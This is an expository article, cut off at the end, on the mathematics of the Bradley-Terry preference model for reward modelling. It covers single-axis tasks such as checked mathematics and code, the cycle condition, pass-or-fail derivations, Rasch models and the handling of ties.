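# When the Bradley-Terry preference model is adequate: mathematical correctness, code tests and other single-axis tasks

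## The Bradley-Terry model and what counts as a single-axis task

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model for the outcomes of pairwise comparisons. It gives each item a single score and derives the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their scores. Statisticians have used it to rank chess players, sports teams, academic journals and wines. Engineers now also use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. In this case, the items are two candidate answers to the same prompt, and a person or a program picks the better one.

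Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers. Response A pairs off the terms and correctly gets 400. Response B drops the last term and gets 361. A person with the answer key, or a program that compares each final answer with 400, records A as the winner. The training data is a long list of such records, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser.

The model suits this kind of prompt unusually well, and a request for a poem much less well. The formula, data format and training procedure are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how well the formula's assumptions about judging hold.

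### From comparisons to scores

Write sA and sB for the scores of the two responses. The model's rule is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95; the probability creeps towards 1 and never gets there. The same rule looks simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

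log-odds(A beats B) = sA − sB

So a lead of about 1.39 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Only differences between scores matter. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Each prompt has its own free constant, the per-prompt constant, which can be added to all the scores for that prompt without changing any comparison between them.

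To fit the scores, one looks for those that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a quantity to minimise, and for one pair it is

loss = −log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if the winner trails by 2. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. This is 0.12 when the winner leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong have the most effect on training.

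A chess federation can keep a separate score for each player because each player plays many games. The same is true of language models on a public leaderboard, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast with preference training data in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The leaderboard compared 130 models over 1.7 million votes, or more than 26,000 matches per model. In preference training data, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a separate score for each response, and the goal is in any case to score responses that do not exist yet.

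The remedy is to learn a function that computes the score from the text. Developers take a language model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word), and add a small linear layer that turns the last token's numbers into one number. The resulting network, called a reward model, reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. During training, it scores the winner and the loser separately, the loss compares the two scores, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Lambert says developers usually make a single pass through the data, since more passes risk overfitting. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Springall, who in 1973 replaced the separate score for each item with a weighted sum of its measured features.

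### Where the formula came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of comparative judgement in 1927, in which each stimulus produces a fluctuating impression and the stronger impression wins. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached what is now the Bradley-Terry formula while working on chess tournaments. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) dates his paper to 1928, while *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) dates it to 1929. In his version each player has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The scores above are the logarithms of those strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is named after them.

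Duncan Luce gave the model a different foundation in 1959. His choice axiom amounts to requiring that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. If the axiom holds for every set of options, then each option can be assigned a strength, and choices between two options follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Machine learning researchers adopted the formula through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's choices train a reward model that then supplies the training signal for another system. The main reference in Lambert's history is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who had people choose between short clips of Atari play. Other researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT.

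### The usual justification

The standard explanation for why people's choices would follow a logistic curve is that judges make errors. Sun and colleagues spell out the three assumptions behind this explanation.

1. Every response to a prompt has a fixed true utility.
2. Each annotator sees that utility shifted by a personal bias, which may differ from response to response, and always picks the response that then looks better.
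3. The difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution.

An annotator with biases bA and bB picks A when sA + bA exceeds sB + bB, or equivalently when bB − bA is less than sA − sB. The difference bB − bA is a standard logistic variable, which falls below x with probability σ(x), so the probability of picking A is σ(sA − sB).

If each bias is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve also known as the double-exponential, the difference between any two biases is logistic. This holds for the difference between A and C even though it is the sum of the difference between A and B and the difference between B and C, and a sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues explain that the two differences are not independent, since both contain the bias on B. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal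 one gives Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar, so the exact shape of the curve is the least worrying of the assumptions.

A fixed utility is a strong assumption for open-ended requests. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on the subject, lists what the single number has to capture: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's psychology and the framing of the comparison. It adds that preferences drift while people label. The assumption is almost entirely safe for a task like summing the first twenty odd numbers, because the right answer is 400 for every annotator on every day. The assumption of judge error seems odd for such a task, since a program that matches final answers has no personal bias. However, pass-or-fail labels lead to the same formula by a second route, which doesn't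 require the judge to make errors.

### Transitivity and the cycle condition

Scores lie on a line, so if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. No set of scores can therefore represent a circular preference. The corresponding property of probabilities is stochastic transitivity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines weak, moderate and strong versions of it. Suppose A beats B with probability at least one half, and B beats C with probability at least one half. Weak transitivity requires A to beat C with probability at least one half. Moderate transitivity requires that probability to be at least the smaller of the other two, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least the larger.

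The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than all of these, because the first two probabilities determine the third exactly. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, which are odds of 4 to 1 in each case. Score differences add, so log-odds add and odds multiply. A must therefore beat C at odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.941. If A instead beats C 85 times in 100, the three responses satisfy even strong transitivity, but no three scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

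The general rule, called the cycle condition, is that the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A must sum to zero. Here they are 1.3863, 1.3863 and −2.7726, which do sum to zero; with 0.85 in place of 0.941, the sum would be 1.04. Hamilton and colleagues give a 1983 argument by Jech that helps explain the number 16. If A and C never meet, they have to be compared through B. A counts as the winner when A beats B and B beats C, C counts as the winner when both results go the other way, and any other outcome is left undecided. The first case has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a ratio of 16. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". Their doubt is reasonable, because under Thurstone's normal curve the same two 0.8s imply 0.954 rather than 0.941.

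The converse also holds. If every pair has a known probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, then scores exist; one can set A's score to zero and give every other response its log-odds against A. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) contains the general result and warns that when some pairs have no comparison, consistency in every triangle is not enough, because the log-odds around a longer loop may still not sum to zero. Preference data for language models is an extreme case. If each response is compared with only one other, the data contains no loops, so nobody can test the cycle condition on it directly. Any reason to believe the condition holds must then come from knowing how the judging works.

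Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to data that violates the condition produces no error message. Okahara and colleagues explain that the estimates converge to the closest approximation that scores allow, and that the distortion is most severe for plain win-loss outcomes. An extreme example is a rock-paper-scissors triangle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. By symmetry the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 0.5 for every pair and misses all three strong preferences. Okahara and colleagues point to studies that found such cycles in animal dominance, competitive games and human judgement. The usual explanation is that the comparisons differ in kind, because either the data mix several rankings or several skills matter and their weights depend on who is matched with whom.

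### Single-axis tasks

A single-axis task, in which responses are judged by one property that orders them all, avoids that problem. The property might be whether the final answer equals 400 or whether a program passes its tests. With only two levels, pass and fail, A cannot beat B while B beats C, because B would have to fail to lose to A and pass to beat C. Preferences therefore cannot form a circle.

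A training set for such a task needs no annotators. A checker, meaning any procedure that returns pass or fail, grades the responses to a mathematics problem, and each training pair has a right answer as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. A network trained on such pairs with the loss above is still a Bradley-Terry model, though Lambert notes that some of the literature calls it an "outcome reward model", a name that properly belongs to networks trained on single responses labeled right or wrong.

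Single-axis tasks overlap with verifiable ones, those for which a checker exists, but a task can be either one without the other. A checker may not cover everything that people want. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter but not the quality of the poem, and a reader who compares two such poems will weigh both. The request is therefore verifiable but, with that reader as judge, not single-axis. A task can also be single-axis without being verifiable. Mathematicians may rank handwritten proofs purely by whether they are valid, although no program can check the proofs as they stand.

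Whether a task has a single axis therefore depends on the judging as much as on the prompt. A response C to the odd-numbers problem might make two mistakes that cancel out and still reach 400. A checker that looks only at final answers would give C the same score as A, but a teacher who also wants sound working would give it a lower one, because the teacher is judging two properties, the answer and the working.

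### Three meanings of "adequate"

To call the model adequate for a task can mean three different things, and a model may pass on one and fail on another.

In the strictest sense, the model is adequate if its probabilities are correct, so that the favoured response wins eight times in ten among pairs for which the model predicts 0.8. This requires the cycle condition, which a single axis does not guarantee. Suppose three programs pass ten, six and two of their ten tests, and a labeller who reads the counts correctly presses the wrong key one time in five. The better program then wins with probability 0.8 in every pairing, but the cycle condition requires 0.941 for the best against the worst. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.97 apart. They predict 0.725 for neighbours and 0.875 for the two extremes, instead of 0.8 for every pair.

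The model still ranks the three programs correctly, so it is adequate if the better response only needs to get the higher score. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency. They argue that it is enough for picking good responses, because any transformation of the true scores that preserves their order leaves the same response with the highest score.

The remaining meaning of "adequate" concerns results. People train reward models to select responses by score or to train another model towards high scores, and a reward model is adequate in this sense if doing so gives them what they wanted. Accurate predictions do not guarantee this. Lambert describes an "objective mismatch" in which developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but care about the quality of the system they then train with it. For example, a reward model that predicted the final-answer checker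 perfectly, in both probability and order, would still score response C, with its cancelling mistakes, as highly as A's correct working.

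## Why pass-or-fail outcomes give the Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose a checker grades two responses to the same prompt. Response A passes with probability a and response B with probability b. Assume for now that the verdicts are independent, so knowing one does not change the probability of the other. Four results are possible.

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both pass | ab |
| Only A passes | a(1 − b) |
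| Only B passes | b(1 − a) |
| Both fail | (1 − a)(1 − b) |

If both pass or both fail, the pair is a tie and there is no winner to record. Throw those pairs away and keep the discordant pairs, in which exactly one response passes. Among these,

P(A is the one that passed) = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The expression looks nothing like a logistic curve until one turns it into odds. Dividing the probability that only A passes by the probability that only B passes gives

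a(1 − b) / [b(1 − a)] = [a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)]

which is A's own odds of passing divided by B's. Write logit p for the log-odds of p. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log-odds(A is the one that passed) = logit a − logit b

This is the Bradley-Terry rule with logit a as A's score and logit b as B's, so the probability is σ(logit a − logit b). The formula follows without assuming that judging errors have a logistic distribution, or that there are any judging errors.

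Three responses with pass probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 show the rule at work.

| Pair | Only the first passes | Only the second passes | First wins a discordant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) and B (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| B (0.5) and C (0.2) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| A (0.8) and C (0.2) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.941 |

The scores are 1.386, 0 and −1.386. The arithmetic gives 0.941, the value the cycle condition requires, without any adjustment. This was not the case for the labeller who sometimes pressed the wrong key.

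The result comes from bipartite ranking, a branch of machine learning that studies how to score items labelled positive or negative so that the positives rank above the negatives. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, states the probability as the ratio above, and Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, derive the logistic form. Both papers form pairs by drawing two labelled items at random and drawing again if the labels agree. Menon and Williamson also give an equivalent method, which is to draw one item from the positives and one from the negatives, then flip a fair coin to decide which comes first. This is close to what a developer does when pairing a right solution with a wrong one.

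The share of right solutions in the pool does not affect the formula. If a developer keeps every right solution but only one in ten wrong ones, every response's odds of being right go up tenfold. This factor of ten multiplies both A's odds and B's, so it cancels.

### What the probability of a right answer means

A probability of 0.8 that a finished solution is correct reflects the information available to the scorer, which has the text but not the checker's verdict. The solution's correctness is already fixed, so the response that gave 361 as the sum of the first twenty odd numbers will be wrong every time the checker grades it.

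The pass probability can be read as a frequency among responses that the scorer can't tell apart, such as long algebraic solutions with tidy working and a plausible final answer. If 80 in 100 of them pass, each has a pass probability of 0.8 for that scorer. A better scorer might detect a dropped minus sign in one of them and give it a probability of 0.02. Both numbers can be correct because they rest on different information. A scorer that could solve every problem would give every response a probability of 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite and the formula needs separate treatment.

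Engineers use the same reading when they train reward models on single responses. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that takes a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. To train it, a developer samples solutions from a language model and compares their final answers with the known ones.

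Luo and colleagues' system scores the individual steps of a solution, and the probability of success is easier to picture when the solution is unfinished. A language model continues the solution several times from the same point, and the estimate is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If two out of three do, the estimate is 0.67. The uncertainty here is about text that doesn't exist yet, whereas for a finished solution it is about whether the existing text is correct, which the scorer has failed to determine. The algebra is the same in both cases. Luo and colleagues also describe a pairwise option that uses the Bradley-Terry model to compare alternative next steps after a common beginning.

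With a checker, the randomness in a comparison comes from whether responses that look alike to the scorer turn out right, rather than from annotators' biases as in the usual justification. The judge itself can be perfectly consistent. Sun and colleagues note this kind of alternative in passing, saying that the Bradley-Terry model also follows from a deterministic score and a random game.

### The score that training aims at

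Training a reward model means minimising the loss from the previous section. Let q be the probability that A wins a given discordant pair, and g the gap between the two scores. The average loss over many such pairs is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(g))

The derivative of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = q. The ideal gap is therefore the log-odds of q, which equals logit a − logit b when the verdicts are independent.

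One pair fixes only one gap, but a single scoring function can get every gap right at once by giving each response the log-odds of its pass probability. Any other function that gets them all right can differ only by a constant. Menon and Williamson prove this for the logistic loss, assuming that the scoring function can take any form and that the whole distribution of pairs is available. They allow any two items to meet, so they have one constant for the whole dataset. If responses meet only within a prompt, each prompt has its own, and the ideal score is

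score = log-odds that the response is correct + per-prompt constant

A gap of 1.386 then means that one response's odds of being correct are four times the other's. Pass probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give this gap, but so do 0.5 and 0.2, so the probabilities can't be recovered from the gap alone.

Menon and Williamson also consider a wide class of losses, those that are lowest only when the prediction, passed through some fixed curve, equals the true probability. They show that the logistic curve, stretched or compressed by a constant factor, is the only smooth curve that always allows the best prediction for a pair to be a difference between two separate scores. The proof uses the fact that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons while score gaps add. The gap must therefore be a function of the odds that turns multiplication into addition, and the only continuous functions that do so are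 multiples of the logarithm.

Thurstone's normal curve fails this test, so it combines two neighbouring probabilities of 0.8 into 0.954 instead of the 0.941 in the table. For independent pass-or-fail verdicts, the logistic curve is exact and the normal curve is a close approximation.

Within the logistic family, the scale of the ideal score depends on the loss. For the exponential loss, used in some ranking algorithms, the ideal score is half the log-odds plus a constant. Menon and Williamson find that many losses outside the family still put items in the right order, but the relation between score and probability then depends on the data. They also cite work showing that the hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, can fail to produce a consistent ranking.

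### Ordering responses by pass probability

Picking the better response doesn't require the exact log-odds. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis study which rule makes the fewest mistakes in predicting which of two items has the better label. With two labels, the best rule ranks items by the probability of the good label. Any strictly increasing transformation of that probability gives the same ranking, so the log-odds, the log-probability and the probability itself are all optimal scores.

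The rule should choose A when A is more likely to be the only one that passes, which means a(1 − b) is larger than b(1 − a). Both sides contain −ab, which cancels and leaves a > b. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) uses this comparison to prove that the scorer with the highest AUC orders items by class probability. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

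The same cancellation gives the error added by ranking two responses in the wrong order. Suppose a scorer compares many pairs whose pass probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If it prefers the 0.8 response, it is wrong in the 10% of all pairs, including ties, where only the 0.5 response passes. If it prefers the 0.5 response, it is wrong in 40%. The difference, 0.3, is the gap between the pass probabilities. Clémençon and colleagues show that a scorer's total excess error is the average of this gap over all pairs, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Misordering two responses with pass probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50 therefore adds very little error.

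Even the best scorer makes mistakes if it cannot tell good responses from bad. In the worst case, it gives every response a 50% chance of passing. It then gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, and another half are ties. Low accuracy on discordant pairs may therefore come from the scorer's lack of information rather than a fault in the Bradley-Terry formula.

If only pass probability matters, training on pairs may seem unnecessary. Agarwal observes that logistic regression on single labelled items often ranks well too, because it estimates the class probability. Her main result bounds the ranking error of such a method by how far its ordinary loss is from the minimum. A pointwise classifier and a Bradley-Terry reward model therefore have the same target ranking. With the logistic loss, they also have the same target log-odds, except that the Bradley-Terry scores can all shift by a constant, while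 the classifier's are fixed by how often responses pass in its training data.

### When one verdict carries news about the other

Independence did a lot of work in the derivation, and it is plainly false for many mathematics problems. If A answers 400 and B answers 361, they cannot both be right. The chance that both pass is zero, so the chance that only A passes is simply a, and the chance that only B passes is b. A therefore wins a discordant pair with probability

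a / (a + b) = σ(log a − log b)

This is again the Bradley-Terry model, but the score is now the logarithm of the pass probability instead of its log-odds. It also matches Zermelo's original version, with the pass probability as the strength. If the scorer gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, A's chance is 0.667. With independent verdicts, it would be 0.42/0.54, or 0.778.

Both are cases of a more general formula. Let j be the probability that both responses pass. Then only A passes with probability a − j and only B with probability b − j, so A's chance in a discordant pair is

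(a − j) / (a + b − 2j)

For a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 the result depends on j as follows.

| Relation between the verdicts | Both pass | Only A | Only B | A wins a discordant pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot both pass | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.667 |
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.778 |
| Tend to pass together | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.875 |

A is the favourite in every row because a − j exceeds b − j whenever a exceeds b. The better response is therefore more likely to win a discordant pair whatever the dependence, which affects only the size of its advantage.

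Final-answer mathematics fits the first row. If a checker grades only the final answer, two responses with equivalent answers always tie, so the answers in every discordant pair are mutually exclusive. The score log a is then correct for a scorer that divides probability among the possible answers, for example 60% to 400 and 30% to 361.

The choice of score is less clear-cut, however, because a reward model processes each response separately. Suppose it estimates pass probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B from each response's working alone. If the two pieces of working are separate evidence, learning that the answers conflict removes the "both pass" outcome and leaves the other three in the same proportions. The odds are still 0.42 to 0.12, and A's chance is still 0.778. The conflict lowers the pass probabilities to 0.42/0.82 = 0.512 and 0.12/0.82 = 0.146, and putting these into a/(a +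 b) gives 0.778 again. The log-odds are therefore the right score for probabilities judged one response at a time, and the logarithm is right for probabilities that already take the rival answers into account. A real reward model's probabilities are probably a mix of the two. The distinction matters little for unlikely answers, since the two scores differ by only 0.105 at a pass probability of 0.1. It matters much more near certainty, where the log-odds go to infinity while the logarithm approaches zero.

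Code is closer to the independent case. Many different programs can solve the same problem, and two programs may fail for unrelated reasons, such as an off-by-one error in one and a slow loop in the other. Independence is less plausible when passing depends on a guess about the specification. Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a list, the prompt doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, and a hidden test uses an empty list. Two programs that return zero will both pass or both fail that test. If one returns zero and the other raises an error, at most one can pass.

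Such shared guesses can break the cycle condition when they link some responses more tightly than others. For example, programs A, B and C pass with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A and B depend on the same guess, so the probability that both pass is 0.4 instead of the 0.3 expected under independence. C's verdict is independent of both. The table compares the odds in discordant pairs with those under full independence.

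| Pair | Odds with the shared guess | Odds if all were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A over C | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In the right-hand column, 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25, as the cycle condition requires. With the shared guess, the product is 3 but the actual odds of A over C are still 2.25, so no three scores can reproduce all three comparisons exactly. The order A, B, C is correct throughout, so only the probabilities are affected.

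### The same algebra for ranking solvers

Psychologists who design tests met this algebra long before anyone trained a reward model. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results in 1960 in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

log-odds(correct) = ability − difficulty

Replace the person with a language model or any other solver, and let solvers A and B attempt the same question independently. In a discordant pair, the log-odds that A was the one who solved it are

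(ability of A − difficulty) − (ability of B − difficulty) = ability of A − ability of B

The difficulty cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model with abilities as scores. Suppose solvers A and B attempt the same 1,000 problems, and 80 are solved only by A and 20 only by B. The estimated gap in ability is log(80/20), or about 1.39. The other 900 problems, which both solved or both missed, do not affect this estimate. Test designers often use the same cancellation to compare the difficulty of two questions. They look at people who answered exactly one of the two correctly, and don't need to know how able those people were.

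Responses to a prompt fit the same pattern. The log-odds that a response passes correspond to ability minus difficulty, and the per-prompt constant can absorb the difficulty. Shared uncertainty about difficulty is therefore harmless. Suppose a scorer cannot tell whether a problem is easy, in which case A and B pass with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, or hard, in which case they pass with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. In a discordant pair, the odds that A is the one that passes are 4 to 1 in both cases, so they are 4 to 1 in any mixture of the two, which gives A a chance of 0.8. If the two cases are equally likely, the average pass probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and treating the verdicts as independent would incorrectly give A a chance of 0.775. The Bradley-Terry model still holds, with scores that differ by log 4 rather than by the difference in the log-odds of the averages.

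The cancellation depends on difficulty shifting both log-odds by the same amount. Some questions separate strong solvers from weak ones more sharply than others, and test designers model this by multiplying ability minus difficulty by a factor called discrimination. Difficulty still cancels, but the ability gap is now multiplied by the discrimination. If A's ability exceeds B's by 1, A wins a discordant pair with probability 0.62 on a question with discrimination 0.5, and 0.88 on one with discrimination 2. The Bradley-Terry model still holds on each question alone, with scores multiplied by that question's discrimination, but no single ability gap fits both questions.

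Pooling the two kinds of question breaks the cycle condition. If C's ability is 1 below B's and each kind supplies half the discordant pairs in every pairing, A beats B with probability 0.752, and B beats C with the same probability. Under the cycle condition, A would beat C with probability 0.902, but the true probability is 0.857. The model overstates A's advantage over C but still ranks the three solvers correctly.

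Solvers with several distinct abilities are a worse problem, because the gap between two solvers can change sign from one subject to another. Suppose A is ahead of B by 2 on algebra and behind by 2 on geometry. A then wins 88% of the discordant pairs in algebra and 12% of those in geometry. If the two subjects have equal numbers of discordant pairs, a model with one ability score per solver predicts 50% for both. Correcting this requires a separate score for each subject, whatever the fitting method.

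## Ties and partly passing answers

The derivation from pass-or-fail verdicts covers only pairs in which one response passes and the other fails, and a binary check often leaves few of them. Two independent responses that each pass with probability p tie with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and it reaches 0.82 when p is 0.9. Discarding the ties keeps the Bradley-Terry formula exact. A developer can also break them with a coin flip, but then the formula no longer holds exactly, or extend the model to predict them, but the standard tie models describe a checker's ties badly.

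### Discarding ties

Discarding ties is common practice. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar responses, and that the developers of Qwen2 paired only the most and least preferred of several responses. Chen and colleagues object that this wastes expensive human judgements. The objection is weaker when a program judges the responses, but the program's ties still contain information.

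Suppose A passes with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, so their odds of passing are 9 and 4. Only A passes in 18% of pairs and only B in 8%, a ratio of 2.25, which is 9 divided by 4. Both pass in 72% and both fail in 2%, a ratio of 36, which is 9 times 4. The log of the first ratio is the difference between the two responses' log-odds, and the log of the second, which comes from the ties, is their sum. Discarding the ties therefore loses the overall level of the log-odds, which a Bradley-Terry model can't determine because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change its predictions.

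Some prompts yield no pairs of one right and one wrong response. If a language model solves a problem 95% of the time and a developer samples 16 responses, all 16 will be right in 44% of cases. Eight right and eight wrong responses give 64 usable pairs out of a possible 120, but fifteen right and one wrong give only 15. Problems of medium difficulty therefore supply most of the data. Luo and colleagues made 32 attempts at each of 12,000 training questions and dropped every question with no right answers or no wrong ones. They did this to reduce noise in the labels for individual steps, but finished solutions to those questions would also have produced only ties.

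### Breaking ties with a coin flip

In the pairwise version of their training, Luo and colleagues kept the ties. They compared alternative next steps in a solution, having estimated each step's chance of success from eight sampled continuations. Call the two estimates p and q. A step wins if its continuation succeeds and the other's fails, and each step gets half of the ties:

P(first step preferred) = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2

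Counting every tie as half a win and half a loss gives the same probability. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes this as a common heuristic for ranking language models.

The formula correctly favours the response with the higher pass probability. It also gives the same result however the two verdicts depend on each other, because the probability that both pass cancels out. For pass probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 it gives 0.65, whereas A's chance of winning a discordant pair ranged from 0.667 to 0.875 in the earlier example.

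However, it is not a Bradley-Terry model, because the probability rises linearly with p − q, while the cycle condition requires log-odds to add. For three responses with evenly spaced pass probabilities, the table gives the prediction for the comparison between the extremes based on the two neighbouring comparisons.

| Pass probabilities | Each neighbouring pair | Extremes, Bradley-Terry prediction | Extremes, true value |
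|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.8 |
| 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the top row, 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so Bradley-Terry predicts 9 to 1, or 0.9, for the extremes. The true value is 1 because a response that always passes never loses to or ties with one that always fails. If the pass probabilities fall by d and then by e, the Bradley-Terry prediction corresponds to a total fall of (d + e)/(1 + de), which is always less than d + e. The error is negligible for small differences. Even in the top row, the best-fitting scores for equal numbers of each comparison predict 0.805 for neighbours and 0.945 for the extremes, and the order is correct. The error comes only from the logistic curve. One number per response is still enough, since a straight line with the pass probability as the score would fit exactly.

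Breaking ties with coin flips distorts the comparison more when ties are very common. If A passes with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.95, they tie in 93% of pairs. A wins 72% of the pairs that don't tie, but only 51.5% of all pairs after coin flips. A developer who actually flipped coins would need about fifteen times as many pairs to establish that A is better. Counting ties as half-wins avoids this noise, but the fitted score gap still shrinks from 0.95 to 0.06. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large fraction of comparisons were draws, although it ranked whole systems rather than single responses.

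Luo and colleagues use the formula only when both estimates are positive, so it covers the second row of the table but not all of the first. If one estimate is zero, they regard the choice as straightforward, which fits their view that a partial solution is correct as long as any continuation from it reaches the right answer. If that means the step with the positive estimate always wins, then one success in eight beats none with probability 1, whereas the formula would give 0.5625.

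They compared this pairwise training with training on single steps, using either soft or hard labels. A soft label is the estimated chance of success, and a hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeded and 0 otherwise. The resulting models classified steps as correct or incorrect on a small test set built from the MATH dataset of mathematics problems.

| Training target | Accuracy on single steps |
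|---|---|
| Soft labels | 70.1% |
| Hard labels | 63.3% |
| Pairs | 64.2% |

The comparison between soft and hard labels is the easiest to interpret, and it suggests that the fraction of successful continuations is worth keeping. The result for pairs is harder to interpret because deciding whether a single step is correct requires a cut-off. Pairwise training determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so the right cut-off may differ from one set of alternatives to the next. The test therefore favours training on single steps. The test also includes no model trained with the ties discarded, so it cannot measure the effect of the coin-flip formula. Unlike the correctness of a finished answer, a step's estimate depends on the language model that continues from it.

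### Modelling ties

Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley-Terry model with a tie as a third outcome. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967 for judges who can't perceive small differences. A wins only if its apparent lead exceeds a threshold t, which gives A a winning probability of σ(sA − sB − t) and B one of σ(sB − sA − t). The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's version of 1970 divides the probability in these proportions:

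A wins : B wins : tie = exp(sA) : exp(sB) : ν exp((sA + sB)/2)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues point out that Davidson's model satisfies Luce's choice axiom and Rao and Kupper's does not. In Davidson's model, the odds of A beating B rather than losing to it are still exp(sA − sB), so the comparisons that don't end in a tie follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

Both models depend only on the difference between the scores, so they give every pair of equally strong items the same tie rate, however strong the items are. In Davidson's model, that rate is ν/(2 + ν). With independent pass-or-fail verdicts, the tie rate for two responses with the same pass probability depends on that probability, as the table shows.

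| Pass probability of each | True tie rate | ν that would reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.0 |

Very unequal responses can even tie more often than equal ones. Responses with pass probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6 tie 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two responses at 0.5. With ν set to 2, Davidson's model predicts about 20% for the unequal pair. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that the classical models assume ties are a minority outcome and mean the two competitors are nearly equal. However, a tie between two right answers may mean only that both passed.

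Chess games also violate this assumption. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) analysed 19,453 tournament games between players whose ratings differed by at most 200 points. Draws were more likely when the players' average rating was higher, even after controlling for the rating difference. He therefore let the tie term grow with average strength, and this model fitted 24,888 games from the US Chess Open better than one with a constant ν.

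For a checker, the correct ν can be worked out. If m is the average of the two responses' log-odds of passing, then

ν = exp(m) + exp(−m)

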